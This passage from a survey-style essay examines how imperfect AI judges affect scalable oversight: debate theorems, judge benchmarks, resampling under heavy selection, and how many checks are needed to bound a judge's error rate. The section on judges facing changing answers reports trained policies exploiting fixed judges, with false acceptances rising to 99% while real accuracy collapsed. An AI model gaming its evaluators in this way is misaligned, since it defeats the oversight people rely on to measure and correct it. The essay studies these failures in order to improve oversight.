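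A proof can also assume a less accurate judge if it assumes more about the models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets two advisers change their minds instead of defending fixed answers. It proves that a weak enough judge does at least as well this way as in a debate, provided the advisers' confidence is reasonably accurate. Suppose one adviser starts out right, and the judge can only guess between two competing answers. After a debate, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the advisers instead come to agree on the right answer in 50% of cases and on the wrong one in 20%, a judge who accepts any agreement and guesses in the remaining 30% is right 65% of the time.

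In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. But they assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest adviser, so the theorem does not address the hardest part of the problem.

### Five failures at the same accuracy

The kind of failure depends on which answers the judge gets wrong. In the examples below, half of all answers or claims are correct, and every judge evaluates 95% of all of them correctly. The first three use replicator dynamics, like the earlier example of a rare wrong answer.

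| The judge's mistakes | Form of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of verdicts, at random | Slower learning | Correct answers win, but training takes 11% longer |
| Accepts one kind of wrong answer, 5% of the total | Convergence to the judge's error | Those answers survive, and training stalls at 91% correct |
| Accepts a rarer kind, 1% of the total, and rejects 8% of correct answers | Reversal | The share of correct answers rises above 96%, then falls towards zero |
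| 5% of verdicts at random, in a chain of 20 steps | Compounding | All 20 verdicts are right 36% of the time |
| Rejects 10% of correct claims, in an argument that needs 20 of them | Rejection of sound arguments | The judge accepts the whole argument 12% of the time |

Training stalls when the judge accepts some mistakes as often as correct answers, and it reverses when the judge accepts those mistakes more often than correct answers. Rejecting even a few correct answers can therefore turn a stall into a reversal.

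Errors can compound even when they are random, although independent votes can then reduce the compounding. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies judges that score unfinished answers, and proves a guarantee under a uniform bound on their errors. This strict condition is justified because, according to the paper, errors that look harmless can grow into catastrophic failures while the model is still writing the answer.

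Sound arguments can also lose because of the method, since prover–estimator debate and Irving's protocol both turn away fragile ones.

### What judge benchmarks measure

Early benchmarks for language-model judges mainly tested agreement with human ratings, which often reflected style more than correctness, according to *AJ-Bench* (2026). Later ones test factual accuracy, reasoning and the work of AI agents. A well-known example is *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), in which each item has two answers of similar apparent quality and a reliable label for the better one. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) counts 350 such pairs written by models of the GPT-4 class, including 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

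*RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of longer conversations, with one conversation in each pair clearly worse than the other. The weaker judges did especially badly on particular types of failure, which suggests systematic error that the average score does not show.

What a score means also depends on who supplied the correct verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 test cases for code quality. A model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly compare one model with another.

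Some apparent errors may just be differences in taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 judges with reference labels from 17 sources and found average agreement of 66.5%. Changing the weight given to qualities such as clarity and detail, while keeping each judge's opinions on them, raised agreement to 72.0%. The right weights varied by source, since longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. A theorem that treats preferences as the truth therefore needs to specify whose preferences.

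Differences in taste don't explain all the disagreements between judges. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time. At least one judge must have been wrong in many of the remaining cases.

Researchers can test some assumptions without any labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses 650 questions to check whether a judge's preferences are stable and free of cycles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best models tested, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Cycles matter for DPO because they contradict the Bradley–Terry formula it relies on. The check doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

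Correlation with human scores is also an incomplete measure of a judge's accuracy. If a judge scores every answer one point higher than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never match them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges and found that a high correlation did not guarantee a place in its top tier.

### When the answers change

Benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, and a judge's accuracy can fall when a different model writes them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on mathematical answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge and training method, even though the answering models had not been trained to win the judges' approval. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy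 by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Most judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

The effect is much larger when they are. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and did not change during training. Wang fixed each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table covers five of the judges, all used with the smaller model. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

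| Judge | AUC before training | False positive rate before | False positive rate in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% |

With the OLMo judge, accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge's acceptance rate on the same problems rose from 62% to 100%. None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy gained more than four points of accuracy. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain but didn't collapse.

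Every judge had a clearly positive Youden's index before training. Rad and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because these judges gave graded scores and didn't treat all wrong answers alike. Real judges will often violate the theorem's conditions too, so a positive index before training is poor evidence that training will succeed.

The mistakes were ordinary. One accepted solution had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher starting AUC tended to be harder to fool, so an initial measurement is still useful. But the 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge started almost level and ended ten points apart.

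Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, and better judges may take longer to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies severely exploited judges that did not reason. Policies trained with reasoning judges improved according to both those judges and a stronger model used as the gold standard. This result is encouraging, although the stronger model could make some of the same mistakes as the judges.

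### Light and heavy selection

A judge can also look good under light selection and fail under heavy selection. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, consider a developer who resamples until an answer scores above some threshold. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches:

sp / (sp + 1 − p)

Here p is the model's starting accuracy, and s is how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive a top score. This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve (true positive rate plotted against false positive rate) as the false positive rate approaches zero.

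Suppose the model starts at 30% accuracy, and three judges each accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones at an ordinary threshold. All three raise accuracy to 63%. At a much stricter threshold, the result depends on s, the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers to its rate for wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 63% with the first judge, whose s is 4, and rises to 94% with the second, whose s is 40. The third judge gives its highest scores only to wrong answers, so its s is 0 and accuracy falls to zero.

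Dorner and colleagues prove that results under light selection generally can't distinguish between such cases. They also show that the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the same resampling distribution as the penalty goes to zero, so the problem extends to reinforcement learning.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when a developer draws N answers and submits a random accepted one, false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, this limit is five percentage points with five answers, but with 100 answers it is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A faulty judge can therefore look almost perfect in an experiment with small N.

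### How many checks an assumption needs

If a judge's true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 5% when e is 3/n. So after n checks without an error, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A perfect score on JudgeBench's 350 pairs would therefore only show that the error rate on similar pairs is probably below 0.9%. For a chain of 1,000 steps to have an overall failure rate of 5%, the error rate per step needs to be below 0.005%, which is about 170 times lower. Showing that the rate is that low takes 60,000 checks without an error, or about 95,000 if one error turns up. At ten minutes per check, 60,000 checks would take one person 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of work.

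The result also applies only to answers drawn the same way as those checked. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated verdicts on one answer aren't independent, so they don't count as separate checks.

No sample of this kind can establish a uniform bound. If the judge is badly wrong about an answer the policy gives one time in a million, 60,000 checks have a 94% chance of missing it. Training could later make that answer common. A uniform bound needs other support, such as a proof that the checking program is correct.

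Weaker assumptions take far fewer labels to test. If a judge accepts 40 of 50 correct answers and 20 of 50 wrong ones, its Youden's index is 0.4, with a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.58, so a hundred labels are enough to show that the index is positive for those answers. But the index can change during training, so developers would have to repeat the test.

### Judges weaker than the model they judge

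To use fewer expert labels, developers can have another model judge the answers and then correct for its bias. The judge scores many answers, experts score a small sample of them, and the average difference between the two sets of scores on that sample gives an estimate of the judge's bias. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that, for yes-or-no scores, even the best unbiased method can't reduce the number of expert labels by more than half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right.

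For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 expert labels. A judge that is right at most 90% of the time can reduce this number to about 1,700 at best, however many answers it scores. In experiments, the savings were often smaller.

Without the correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and gives a model one point for each answer that matches its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 95. B shares only 5 and scores 85, although it is the better model.

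This situation is likely to arise whenever a model becomes more capable than its judge. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the policy soon did better. The limit on savings doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Many plans for supervising advanced AI rely on this assumption, so researchers should test it directly for each task.

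### The case for idealized theorems

These theorems are useful even though their assumptions are unrealistic. A perfect judge is the most favorable case, so a method that fails with one needs more than a better judge. Yang and colleagues showed that the best policy under a KL penalty can still favor a bad answer when every label is correct. Lechner and colleagues showed that debaters can settle on a false answer even if every verdict is sound. Li and colleagues showed that every debate protocol in a broad class needs a large number of queries. These problems would be hard to separate from ordinary judge error in experiments with real judges.

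Positive theorems can also isolate one cause of unstable training. The analysis of self-play explains why the last policy may cycle while the average converges, whatever the quality of the judge. If training fails in some other way, researchers have a reason to suspect the judge.

Theory also helps identify what to measure. The ROC result shows that the few answers a judge scores highest determine the outcome under heavy selection. A developer who knows only that the judge is 95% accurate would have little reason to examine those answers. Theory similarly identifies Irving's ε and the stability of arguments in debate as things to measure.

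This defence is strongest for impossibility results and weakest for guarantees of success. A theorem that assumes a perfect judge can show that nothing else in the method prevents success, but it provides no evidence that a real judge is good enough.

### What papers could report

Gupta and Joshi's proposal to report error rates at the start and end of training is a good minimum. Several additions would let readers check a theorem's assumption:

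- The assumption as a number, with the set of answers it covers and whether it concerns the average or every answer.
- The number of checks and an upper limit on the error rate, as well as the observed rate.
- Both error rates for separate types of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) shows how to include such rates in estimates of a model's performance and let them vary between groups of outputs.
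- The error rate among the answers that the judge scores highest, since training favors those.
- The correlation between repeated verdicts, if the proof treats them as independent.
- Whether the judge found the actual mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide solutions in five fields, including medicine and programming, in which experts have marked specific errors. A judge that rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason may fail on the next one.
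- The value of the theorem's bound with the measured numbers put into it.

The last item takes little extra work and would often be the most informative. Suppose experts check 2,000 steps from a trained model's own reasoning and find 30 that the judge got wrong. The observed error rate is 1.5%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2%. If a chain fails only when the judge misjudges one of its steps, adding up that 2% for each step gives a failure rate of at most 10% for a five-step chain. At 50 steps the bound reaches 100%, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.
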